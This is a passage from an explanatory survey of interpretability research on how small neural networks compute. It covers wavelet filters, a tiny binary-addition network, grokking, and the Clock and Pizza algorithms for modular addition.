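| Scattering algorithm, further training, no penalty | 19.3% | 43.3% |
| Scattering algorithm, further training, strongest penalty | 19.1% | 40.8% |

Starting from the algorithm helped at both sizes, but it wasn't always the best choice. With enough training images, a rival design did better on MinC-2500, the dataset least like pure textures. That design keeps its wavelets fixed and learns how to combine their outputs.

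To find out whether the trained weights still implemented the algorithm, Zhang and colleagues first checked whether each filter's weights still summed to roughly zero, as any wavelet's must. They then measured how far each filter was from the closest Morlet wavelet. Finally, they compared the orientations, frequencies and widths of these Morlet wavelets with those of the original wavelets, because an arbitrary collection of wavelets would not be a scattering transform.

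Most filters stayed wavelet-like, and a stronger penalty kept them closer to their starting values. The worst filter in each network drifted further with more training data. In networks with random starting weights, even the typical filters clearly failed the first check, so these networks could not be interpreted as collections of wavelets. They still learned to classify textures to some extent, by some other method.

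Ordinary training therefore doesn't produce this algorithm, at least with this design and these four collections, even though networks that start from the algorithm classify more accurately. The measurements pool filters from the whole network, so they don't contradict the common finding of Gabor filters in the first layer of networks trained on millions of photographs. They also describe the shapes of individual filters and provide less information about the new connections between channels, which could change what the network computes even if every filter still looks like a wavelet.

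## Binary addition by analogue sums in a tiny network

Computers process bits, which are either 0 or 1, using logic gates. These are circuits that compute functions such as "both" or "either but not both". In 2023 the programmer Casey Primozic trained a small network to add two eight-bit numbers and expected its neurons to act as logic gates. He describes in *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* how the network instead turned the two numbers into graded signals and used waves to find the bits of the answer.

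### Adding with carries

In binary, 3 is 011 and 6 is 110. Bit 0, on the right, is worth 1, bit 1 is worth 2 and bit 2 is worth 4. A ripple-carry adder works from right to left, like a pupil adding decimal numbers:

- Bit 0: 1 + 0 gives 1, with nothing to carry.
- Bit 1: 1 + 1 gives 0, carry 1.
- Bit 2: 0 + 1 + the carried 1 gives 0, carry 1.

The full answer is 1001, or 9. If there is room for only three bits, the last carry is lost and the answer wraps around to 001, or 1.

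A carry may have to pass through all eight positions, as it does in 11111111 + 00000001. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version of this adder that alternates between summing and carrying and can take 16 steps for eight-bit numbers. Primozic thought his network might need at least eight layers for the same reason.

### The network

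Primozic started with five layers and several thousand parameters, then removed layers and neurons for as long as training still succeeded. The smallest network had 16 inputs, one for each bit of the two numbers, and three layers of 12, 10 and 8 neurons. It had 422 parameters, including a bias (a constant added to the weighted sum) for each neuron. The inputs were −1 for a 0 and +1 for a 1, and the eight outputs used the same code. The training examples were random pairs of numbers with their sums modulo 256.

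The best networks correctly added all 32,385 pairs that Primozic tested. That is about half of the 65,536 ordered pairs of eight-bit numbers, although he describes them as all the possible inputs. At the smallest size, training reached a perfect solution only from lucky starting weights.

The last two layers used tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The first layer used Ameo, an activation function that Primozic created and introduced in *Logic Through the Lens of Neural Networks*. Ameo is about −1 for inputs of −3 or less, rises to +1 at −1, falls to −1 at 1, then rises again and stays near +1 for inputs of 3 or more. It looks like a flattened piece of a sine wave and crosses zero near −2, 0 and 2.

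### From bits to waves

Most first-layer neurons had weights that roughly doubled from each bit to the next. One neuron's weights on the three lowest bits, for example, were 0.41, 0.82 and 1.65, and almost the same for both numbers. The weighted sum is then proportional to the sum of the two numbers, apart from a constant. Electronic circuits called digital-to-analogue converters work on the same principle, with resistances that double from bit to bit. The neuron therefore adds the numbers and converts the result to a graded signal before applying its activation function.

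The bits of the answer depend on this sum in a regular way. As a sum *s* counts up from zero, bit 0 goes 0, 1, 0, 1, bit 1 goes 0, 0, 1, 1, and bit 2 goes 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, after which each pattern repeats. Bit *k* thus has period 2^(*k*+1), and it is 1 in the second half of each period. (Primozic gives the periods as 1, 2 and 4, but those are the gaps between flips.) For *s* = 9:

- Bit 0 has period 2. The remainder of 9 is 1, which is in the second half, so the bit is 1.
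- Bit 1 has period 4. The remainder is 1, in the first half, so the bit is 0.
- Bit 2 has period 8. The remainder is again 1, in the first half, so the bit is 0.

The result is 001, without any carrying.

Primozic plotted the outputs of several first-layer neurons against the sum and found smooth waves with periods of 4, 8 and 32. Ameo doesn't repeat, but it can produce these waves over the limited range each neuron needs. The neuron for bit *k* doesn't need the higher bits, because they change the sum by whole periods. The lowest *k* + 1 bits of two numbers add up to less than two periods, and bit *k* flips at most three times over that range, so Ameo's three zero crossings are just enough.

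A three-bit adder built on this principle needs one neuron for each output bit. Here is how it adds 3 and 6, with a positive output standing for 1.

| Output bit | Weights on bits 0, 1, 2 of each number | Bias | Input to Ameo | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | −1 | −1 | positive | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5, 1, 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | negative | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 | negative | 0 |

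In the last row, the number 3 contributes 0.25 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.25 and 6 contributes −0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.25. With the bias, the total is 0.75.

The trained network contains neurons very close to these. The twelfth has weights of about 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 on bits 0 to 3 of both numbers, and a bias of about −1/16. (This assumes that the printed weights start with the lowest bit. Primozic's written example puts the highest bit first, but the weights don't make sense in that order.) If *T* is the sum of the two numbers' lowest four bits, these weights and the bias produce

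$$\frac{T-15.5}{8},$$

which changes sign between 15 and 16, exactly where a carry into bit 4 begins. Without the bias, a total of 15 would fall on zero. The neuron also has a weight of −1 on bit 4 of one number and +1 on bit 4 of the other. If those bits are equal they cancel, and if they differ they shift the input by 2, which reverses the sign of Ameo's output. The result is negative whenever bit 4 of the answer is 1 and positive whenever it is 0, so later layers only have to reverse it.

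The sixth neuron does the same for bit 0. Its main weights are about 1 and −1, on the lowest bits of the two numbers, and it acts as an ordinary logic gate whose output is positive when those bits differ. Nothing can carry into the lowest position, so the gate and the wave are equivalent there.

According to Primozic, the later layers mostly route and combine these signals and push them towards −1 or +1. The highest bits need more combining, because a single neuron that handled bit 7 the way the twelfth neuron handles bit 4 would have to distinguish inputs only 1/64 apart. Three neurons have weights of about 1 or −1 on bit 7, but two of them have no weight on the three lowest bits, so information about carries from those bits must come from other neurons.

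Primozic's account of these combinations is less convincing. He approximates one as −sin(*x*/2) + sin(*x*/4) − sin(*x*/6) and notes that it resembles sin(*x*/2 + π), a shifted wave that no first-layer neuron produces. But sin(*x*/2 + π) equals −sin(*x*/2), so the other two terms make the match worse. He did not know whether the resemblance was a coincidence.

The evidence is better for the first layer than for the later ones, because anyone can check the printed weights by hand. Primozic rounded parameters during training when they came close to values such as 1, 0.5 or −0.25, which made the doubling pattern easier to see. The rounding can't have created the pattern, since it also appears in weights that aren't round, such as 0.41, 0.82 and 1.65, where each is roughly twice the one before. He also found similar patterns every time he trained the network. He didn't ablate or patch anything,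 so his explanation of the later layers rests on his reading of their weights.

### How much the activation function mattered

Primozic had designed Ameo so that a single neuron could compute "either but not both", something a single neuron with an S-shaped activation function can't do. He wrote that using Ameo for addition "almost felt like cheating". With tanh in every layer, he could not get a network of the same size to learn the task. When he replaced Ameo with a sine function, the network learned much the same solution, with weights that were fractions of π.

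Theory also suggests that a sine activation function reduces the number of neurons a network needs. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) studies two-layer networks that add several numbers and keep the remainder after division by *p*. Two sine neurons are enough for any fixed number of inputs, while a ReLU network needs more neurons as the number of inputs grows. For a ReLU network that finds the last digit of the sum of 100 decimal digits, the paper's formula gives a minimum of eight neurons.

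Several ordinary neurons can combine to produce a wave. In the 1980s, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained networks of S-shaped units to decide whether an odd number of input bits were on. One hidden unit came on when at least one bit was on, another when at least two were, and so on, and their output weights alternated between positive and negative. With three bits on, the output receives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with two it receives 1 − 1 = 0. Eight-bit addition by this method would take two units for the lowest output bit and three for each of the other seven, or 23 in total. Primozic's first layer had only 12 units, which may be why tanh failed there.

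Rumelhart and colleagues also found digital-to-analogue conversion without a special activation function. A network that tested whether a six-bit string was symmetrical learned weights in the ratio 1:2:4 on each half, with opposite signs. Each three-bit pattern therefore produced its own sum, which only its mirror image could cancel. They also trained networks to add two-bit numbers. The smallest possible network has two hidden units that act as carries, but training got stuck about half the time. In a run with three hidden units, one unit came on when the sum was less than two. The researchers called another unit's rule more complicated, but their table of activations shows that it came on exactly when the sum was less than four. So at least two of the three units responded to the size of the whole sum.

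Networks that receive the bits one position at a time tend to learn to carry. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state from one step to the next, to add binary numbers using ReLU units. Its states formed four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. Their software converted the network into a short program, a ripple-carry adder, which they proved correct for all binary numbers. In *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, Anselmi (2026) obtained a carry with tanh units and a state of two numbers, using a custom training objective and as few as 16 example additions. Recurrent networks don't always learn to carry correctly, however. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), a search that favoured simple networks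 found one that stores the carry and adds any two numbers correctly, but conventional recurrent networks never scored above 79.4% on the test numbers.

Primozic later used the same kind of activation function in recurrent networks. In *Growing Sparse Computational Graphs with RNNs*, most of the solutions he analysed were small circuits of logic gates. The exception was a network that checked whether brackets were balanced, which tracked the nesting depth by moving a graded value up or down by 0.04 for each bracket.

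The activation function probably explains why 12 neurons were enough and why their waves were so clean. The graded sum itself seems to owe more to the way the task was presented. A network that sees every bit at once can add the whole numbers with one set of weights, while a recurrent network has to remember something between positions, and a carry is all it needs. Transformers see all the digits too, but at separate positions. In the small ones studied in *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024), the first layer determined whether each pair of digits added up to at least 10, and attention in the second passed the carry to the next position. (Larger language models also represent numbers with waves of several periods, without an activation function chosen for the purpose.)

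### Pudding and convexity

In *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks*, Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023) at MIT looked for unexpected algorithms more systematically, using an even simpler task. Their networks had to add up the absolute values of 16 numbers. For example, 3 and −2 would give 3 + 2 = 5. Each network had 48 hidden neurons with the swish activation function, which is similar to the ReLU but smooth.

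The researchers trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, rather than training these networks' weights directly. A setting called β determined how strongly training favoured simple patterns of weights over accurate answers. The researchers repeated the experiment with 33 random seeds and a wide range of β, and found three algorithms.

They had expected only the one they call double-sided. It uses two neurons for each input, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so 16 inputs need 32 neurons.

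The pudding algorithm was the most common. It relies on the identity

$$\sum_i |x_i| = 2\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i) + \sum_i x_i .$$

The plain sum on the right is correct for positive inputs but subtracts the size of each negative input instead of adding it. Adding twice that size corrects this. For 3 and −2, the plain sum is 1 and the correction is 2 × 2 = 4, which makes 5. Doubling the sum of the positive inputs and subtracting the plain sum gives the same total.

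The correction takes one neuron per input. A single additional neuron can pass the plain sum through the hidden layer if a large bias keeps that neuron switched on. For example, with a bias of 100, a sum of 1 is recovered as ReLU(100 + 1) − 100 = 1. The calculation therefore needs only 17 neurons, fewer than the researchers had thought possible. The generated networks almost always performed the calculation imperfectly, and they spread the plain sum over all 32 spare neurons.

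The convexity algorithm is only approximate. The sum of absolute values is convex, meaning its graph is bowl-shaped. The network adds the outputs of 48 neurons with random input weights in equal proportions, which also produces a convex function. If the weights come from a bell curve, the total is roughly proportional to the straight-line length √(*x*₁² + … + *x*₁₆²). That length usually increases with the sum of absolute values, but not always. For example, (4, 0) and (2, 2) both have a sum of 4, but their lengths are 4 and about 2.8.

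Liao and colleagues recognised the algorithms from drawings of the networks. A program placed the neurons on a page so that they repelled one another while strong weights pulled them together, and each algorithm produced its own symmetrical pattern. The researchers then defined measurements to classify the rest automatically:

- Double-sidedness is high if every input has both a strongly positive and a strongly negative weight, as the double-sided algorithm requires.
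- The size of the largest weight is low for convexity, which has no dedicated connections between inputs and neurons.

The networks fell into three rough clusters, though the researchers chose the boundaries by hand. Convexity always appeared first in training. It could then develop into pudding or the double-sided algorithm, and pudding sometimes turned into the double-sided algorithm. Networks generated with a strong preference for simplicity often remained at convexity. The double-sided algorithm was the most accurate and the hardest to learn.

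For comparison, the team trained the same small network in the ordinary way, adjusting its weights directly. It was more accurate than the generated networks but much harder to interpret. The researchers had only a hypothesis about how it works. It may use a messy variant of the pudding algorithm, in which several neurons share one input and the rest correct the slopes through irregular weights. Even smaller networks trained to find the second-largest of a few numbers have proved hard to explain. The three clean algorithms show what a network can do when training favours simple weights, but they are weaker evidence of what ordinary training produces.

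## Modular addition by rotating around a circle

On a clock face, 9 + 5 = 2 because the hours start again after 12. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers, dividing by 12 and keeping the remainder. Any whole number *p* can replace 12, and the numbers involved are then 0 to *p* − 1. Primozic's network added modulo 256, but it received its numbers as bits. The networks in this section receive each number as a separate symbol without digits, so nothing in the input indicates that 5 comes before 6 or that 10 is twice 5.

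### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of operations such as addition, subtraction and division modulo 97. Each table has one entry for every pair of numbers. The network was trained on a random subset of the entries and then had to fill in the rest.

In one run on division, the network trained on half the table and got nearly all of those entries right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to master those entries. Power and colleagues used the name grokking for this pattern, in which accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after the network has memorised the training examples.

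The delay depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. In a table of permutations, when 25 to 30% of the entries were used for training, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical delay by 40 to 50%. With much larger training sets, the two accuracies rose roughly together. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other changes to training. For a few operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network only memorised the training entries, even when trained on 95% of the table.

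Later work found grokking outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Barez and colleagues explain that the size of the starting weights controls it. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found it in linear regression. Modular addition remains the standard example because researchers know a great deal about what the network has learned by the end of training. Power and colleagues got the first hint of what it learns when they plotted the output weights for addition and saw the numbers arranged in a circle, each one 8 more than the last.

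### The Clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer uses to add modulo 113. The transformer has four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads two numbers *a* and *b* followed by an equals sign, and at the equals sign it produces a score for each of the 113 possible answers. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

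The algorithm, which other researchers later named the Clock, first places each number on a circle. It puts the number *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The whole number *k* is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers 0 to *p* − 1 wind around the circle. An ordinary clock has *p* = 12 and *k* = 1, so each hour is 30 degrees. The embedding holds the coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which on a clock face are the height above the centre and the distance to the right of it.

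The network then has to add two angles, although it has only their coordinates. Two identities from school trigonometry do this:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

On an ordinary clock with radius 1, the number 2 is 0.5 above the center and 0.87 to the right, and the number 1 is 0.87 above and 0.5 to the right. For 2 + 1, the first identity gives a height of 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives a distance to the right of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, which is the position of three o'clock.

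The score of a candidate answer *c* is

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

For a given *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants, so they can serve as output weights, making the score a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The network never has to subtract *p*, because going *p* steps around the circle returns to the same point.

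A weighted sum can compute everything in the identities except the products. Attention can compute products because a head multiplies the share it gives to a position by the value it copies from there. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the share that each head gave to *a* was about one half plus a wave in *a* minus the same wave in *b*. Two heads multiplied this share by values that were waves of the same frequency as those in the share, 35 in one head and 52 in the other. The other two heads had opposite patterns that cancelled out, and mainly made the embeddings larger. The network also used three other frequencies, so the MLP must have supplied most of the products for those. A ReLU can approximate a product because its graph bends upwards, like that of a square, and (*x* + *y*)² contains the product 2*xy*.

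### Why one circle isn't enough

With *p* = 113 and frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, a gap of only 0.0015. A different single frequency doesn't widen the gap between the best and second-best scores, because 113 is prime and changing the frequency only rearranges the same 113 points on the circle. At frequency 14, for example, the neighbours drop to 0.71, but an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.9985, because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn.

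Adding several frequencies solves the problem, because an answer that is nearly right on one circle is usually far off on another. Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal strength, the scores would be as follows.

| Error in the answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
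| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

An error of 16 is the worst case. No wrong answer gets more than 2.59, so the right one wins by at least 2.4.

### The evidence for it

Nanda and colleagues first took Fourier transforms of the weights. Of 56 possible frequencies, the embedding had sizeable components at only six, and the later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from the neurons to the scores were almost entirely combinations of the ten sine and cosine waves at these five frequencies. Along the corresponding ten directions in the MLP's activations, cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

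The team then removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, and the trained network's loss was 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything from the scores except these five lowered the loss by 70%. Deleting only the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing.

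The formula performs better than the network it explains, which is unusual and means that whatever the formula leaves out is mostly noise, at least for getting answers right. Four more networks with different random starting weights gave similar results, each with its own three or four frequencies. The explanation of individual neurons is less exact. A formula with one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, but it fit the other 79 less well.

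### What happens before the jump

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two progress measures to track how the circuit formed across saved stages of training. The restricted loss keeps only those frequencies in the network's scores, so it falls as the Clock improves. The excluded loss is measured on the training examples with those frequencies removed, so it stays low as long as the network can rely on memorized answers.

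For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss as the network memorised the examples. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the network gradually shifted from memorisation to the Clock. The excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses barely moved. From pass 9,400 to about 14,000, the sum of the squared weights dropped sharply and the test loss suddenly fell, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with a circuit that already worked.

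The sudden jump in accuracy therefore comes at the end of a gradual process. Barez and colleagues describe a widely used explanation, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete and weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights. It correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network that has generalised returns to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. (Why the generalising circuit should consist of waves is a separate question, with a theory of its own.)

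It is still unclear whether grokking requires regularisation. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of it, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. Noise from training on small random batches may have had a similar effect. The progress measures also don't yet predict when the jump will come, and computing them requires the finished network, because nobody knows beforehand which frequencies to keep.

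### The Pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59, using constants in place of learned attention shares so that attention could add the two embeddings but not multiply them. The networks still learned the task perfectly, and their embeddings still formed circles.

Adding two points on a circle gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos wa+\cos wb\\ \sin wa+\sin wb\end{pmatrix}=2\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\end{pmatrix}.$$

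The result is a vector of length 2|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|. It points at half the summed angle, or in exactly the opposite direction if the cosine in front is negative. On an ordinary clock, these pairs all add up to 6:

| Pair | Height of the summed point | Distance to the right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 + 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 + 4 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 1 + 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 + 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 + 10 | 0 | −1.73 |
| 9 + 9 | 0 | −2 |

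On a clock face, the midpoints between pairs of numbers that add up to 6 modulo 12 lie on the line from nine o'clock to three o'clock. Every other answer has its own line through the centre. The points closer to one line than to any other form two opposite slices of the disc, which is how the Pizza algorithm got its name.

To find the answer, the network has to double the angle and treat the two ends of each line alike. Absolute values do both, and two ReLUs make an absolute value. If *t* is an angle, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| stays within about 0.17 of cos 2*t*. For a summed point with height *x* and distance *y* to the right, the network can therefore compute

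$$|x|-|y| \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|x+y|-|x-y|}{\sqrt2},$$

which are approximately cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), each multiplied by the length of the vector. For 2 + 4 this gives −1.73 and 0, a point directly below the centre, at six o'clock. For 9 + 9 it gives −2 and 0, in the same direction. Output weights of cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) then produce a score proportional to

$$\Big|\cos\!\Big(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big|\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

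This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. If they lie opposite each other, the factor is zero. On a 12-hour clock, 0 + 6, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 all land at the centre, although their answers are 6, 8 and 10. With a prime modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak scores.

Using several circles makes up for some of this. A Pizza network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly when Zhong and colleagues kept only the leading circle in its embeddings, and 91.4% when they kept three. A standard transformer reached 100% with three. The Pizza network's embeddings also contained three more circles, each with twice the angle per step of one of the main ones. Doubling the angles brings opposite points together, so these circles work best where the main ones fail. But the scores they add have the wrong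 sign when *a* and *b* are close, so they can only correct the main circles, and on their own they got 16.7% of the answers right.

The most direct evidence comes from the weights of a related network without attention, in which 44 neurons served one of the circles. Zhong and colleagues put these neurons' weights into a formula and moved a point once around the circle. The neurons' combined output was very close to a wave that completes two cycles per turn, as doubling the angle requires.

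### Telling Clocks from Pizzas

Zhong and colleagues devised two tests that don't require reading weights. One of them, gradient symmetry, compares how a score responds to small changes in the embeddings of *a* and *b*. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the two responses are identical. The Clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings together, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other, just as the slope of *xy* is *y* when *x* changes and *x* when *y* changes. The average similarity was 99% for the network with constant attention and 33% for the standard transformer.

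The distance test checks whether the scores of right answers depend on *a* − *b*, as they should in a Pizza. It divides the spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference by the spread among all pairs. A result near 0 means that the difference determines the score, and a result near 1 means that it hardly matters. The result was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the standard transformer.

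Zhong and colleagues then trained many one-layer transformers that mixed constant and learned attention in different proportions. At a width of 128, most networks with little learned attention used the Pizza algorithm and most with a lot used the Clock algorithm, with a fairly sharp transition. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher proportion of learned attention. They suggest that this is because an attention share is a single number however wide the network is, while the other layers gain capacity with width. Even with fully learned attention, one network went through a Pizza-like stage early in training. Some networks, especially deep ones, didn't use circles. Their embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, which the team didn't explain.

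### One algorithm or two

If small changes to a network's design lead to different algorithms, explaining one network is less helpful for understanding another. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), at McGill University and elsewhere, argue that the two algorithms differ less than they seem to. They compare both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

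Modulo 66, a neuron whose output is a wave of frequency 11 takes the same value for any two numbers that leave the same remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, no two numbers land on exactly the same point on the circle, but the neuron still responds to a group of numbers that lie close together there. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer to one group, and several groups together identify it.

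They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network picks *m* frequencies at random from those available modulo *n*. The right answer then has a total score of *m*, and it beats every wrong answer by more than δ*m* with probability at least ρ if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

Four frequencies are enough to give a 10% lead with a probability of one half when *n* = 113, and eight are enough when *n* = 11,300. The number of frequencies in trained Clocks, Pizzas and plain MLPs also grew roughly with the logarithm of *n*. A network with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding instead learns about *n*/2 frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

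Their template describes what the networks have in common, but it is loose enough to fit both algorithms, so it can't settle whether a given network multiplies coordinates or adds points. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, looked at this more directly. The input to a typical first-layer neuron, before its ReLU, is close to cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ′), where φ and φ′ are constants for that neuron. If the two constants are equal, this becomes

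$$(\cos wa+\cos wb)\cos\varphi-(\sin wa+\sin wb)\sin\varphi,$$

which is a weighted sum of the two coordinates in the Pizza algorithm. All the neurons at one frequency then receive a point on the Pizza's disc and nothing more.

The team trained 703 networks of each of four designs. The constants were mostly equal in transformers with learned attention and in those with constant attention, and the two kinds were almost indistinguishable by this measure. In a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs for the frequency the team plotted, and the points formed a disc. The exception was a plain MLP that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its neurons kept the positions of *a* and *b* separate, which takes four coordinates and forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Adding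 the coordinates in pairs turns the torus into the disc.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. Their conclusion is convincing as a description of what enters the MLP, but it doesn't invalidate Zhong and colleagues' tests, which concern how the final scores depend on the inputs. The two networks clearly differed in those tests. If a network with a distance score of 0.85 also starts from a disc, its later steps or its other frequencies must compensate for most of the Pizza's weakness.

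In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (November 2026), Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid returned to the network that Nanda and colleagues had analysed. They tested how closely its MLP output follows the Clock's formula when an input moves smoothly, including to points between the numbers. The Clock's two identities amount to multiplying complex numbers. If one input stays fixed, multiplication rotates and rescales the plane, so a tiny circle of inputs remains a circle.

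In the trained network, tiny circles usually became ellipses, with a median ratio of length to width between 1.9 and 2.6 across the five frequencies. The network also mirrored the picture in some regions, which covered about 1% of the sampled points at frequency 14 and 21% at frequency 42. The team's distortion measure, which is 0 for a perfect circle, was typically 0.30 to 0.45, compared with 0.94 before training. It had already reached its final level by pass 1,400, when the network had only finished memorising. It was also almost unrelated to how far the network favoured the right answer over the others in individual cases, with correlations no stronger than 0.026.

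The network still adds all 12,769 pairs correctly, so this distortion doesn't contradict the evidence for waves. But it shows that the identities describe the network's results at 113 points per circle better than they describe the function that produces them. An ideal Pizza keeps a point's distance from the centre and doubles its angle, so it stretches tiny circles to exactly twice their width. With the absolute-value approximation, the ratio is about 2.4. Both ratios fall within the measured range. At frequency 14, the mirrored regions also lie where the two inputs are nearly opposite, which is where a Pizza breaks down. Other functions could produce similar ratios, but the measurements fit Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' disc better than they fit exact multiplication.

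### Multiplication and pictures of letters

The same approach works for multiplication modulo a prime if the numbers are reordered. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then they repeat. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying numbers therefore means adding their exponents around a circle of six positions. Power and colleagues pointed out that the two tasks are indistinguishable to a network given only arbitrary symbols. Earlier researchers had analyzed multiplication with ordinary Fourier transforms and found a mix of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead uses waves that follow the exponents, which extends the Clock to a transformer trained on multiplication.

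In April 2026, Kim, Park and colleagues found similar waves in an image generator (*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*). It was a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. The model received pictures of two letters and had to draw a third. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, so given B and C, it should draw D, because 1 + 2 = 3.

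When each letter had one fixed picture, the model grokked. Its attention shares and values contained waves at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9, and the input to the following MLP consisted mostly of products of those waves. Along directions associated with the correct picture, these products combined as the two identities require, and the combinations explained 87 to 96% of the variance. Nanda and colleagues obtained similar evidence from activations.

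With 256 handwritten versions of each letter, the original design failed to generalise, even when the team made it wider. It generalised after they added an MLP before the attention layer. The MLP sorted the varied handwriting into clearer groups by letter, and the model then drew the right letter for 94% of unseen pairs.

Kim and colleagues also found when the model does its arithmetic. Partway through the 50-step drawing process, they replaced the unfinished picture with an equally noisy picture of a wrong letter. Early on, the model could still change it into the right letter. From step 20 onwards, it never did and only cleaned up the wrong one. The ring of points in its activations faded over the same period. Across different values of *p* and two alphabets, the moment when the waves broke up fastest was a good predictor of when the model stopped correcting the letter.

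## Why training produces sine waves in modular addition

Most of the networks in the previous section add with waves, but the task doesn't require them. A network could memorise the addition table instead. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) even constructs a network that gets every sum right with weights that mix many frequencies. Something about training must therefore favour waves, and researchers can now explain most of this effect mathematically for networks with a single hidden layer. Such explanations are possible in few cases, which Simon and colleagues compare to the hydrogen atom in physics.

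### What the network learns

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 512 ReLU neurons trained to add modulo 23. Each neuron has one input weight for each of the 23 numbers and uses the same weights for both inputs. Given 3 and 5, it adds its weights for those numbers, applies the ReLU, and multiplies the result by a separate output weight for each possible answer to contribute to that answer's score. The team used AdamW, a common version of gradient descent, and trained on all 529 pairs, which made training more stable and the result easier to interpret.

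After training, the weights had a very regular form:

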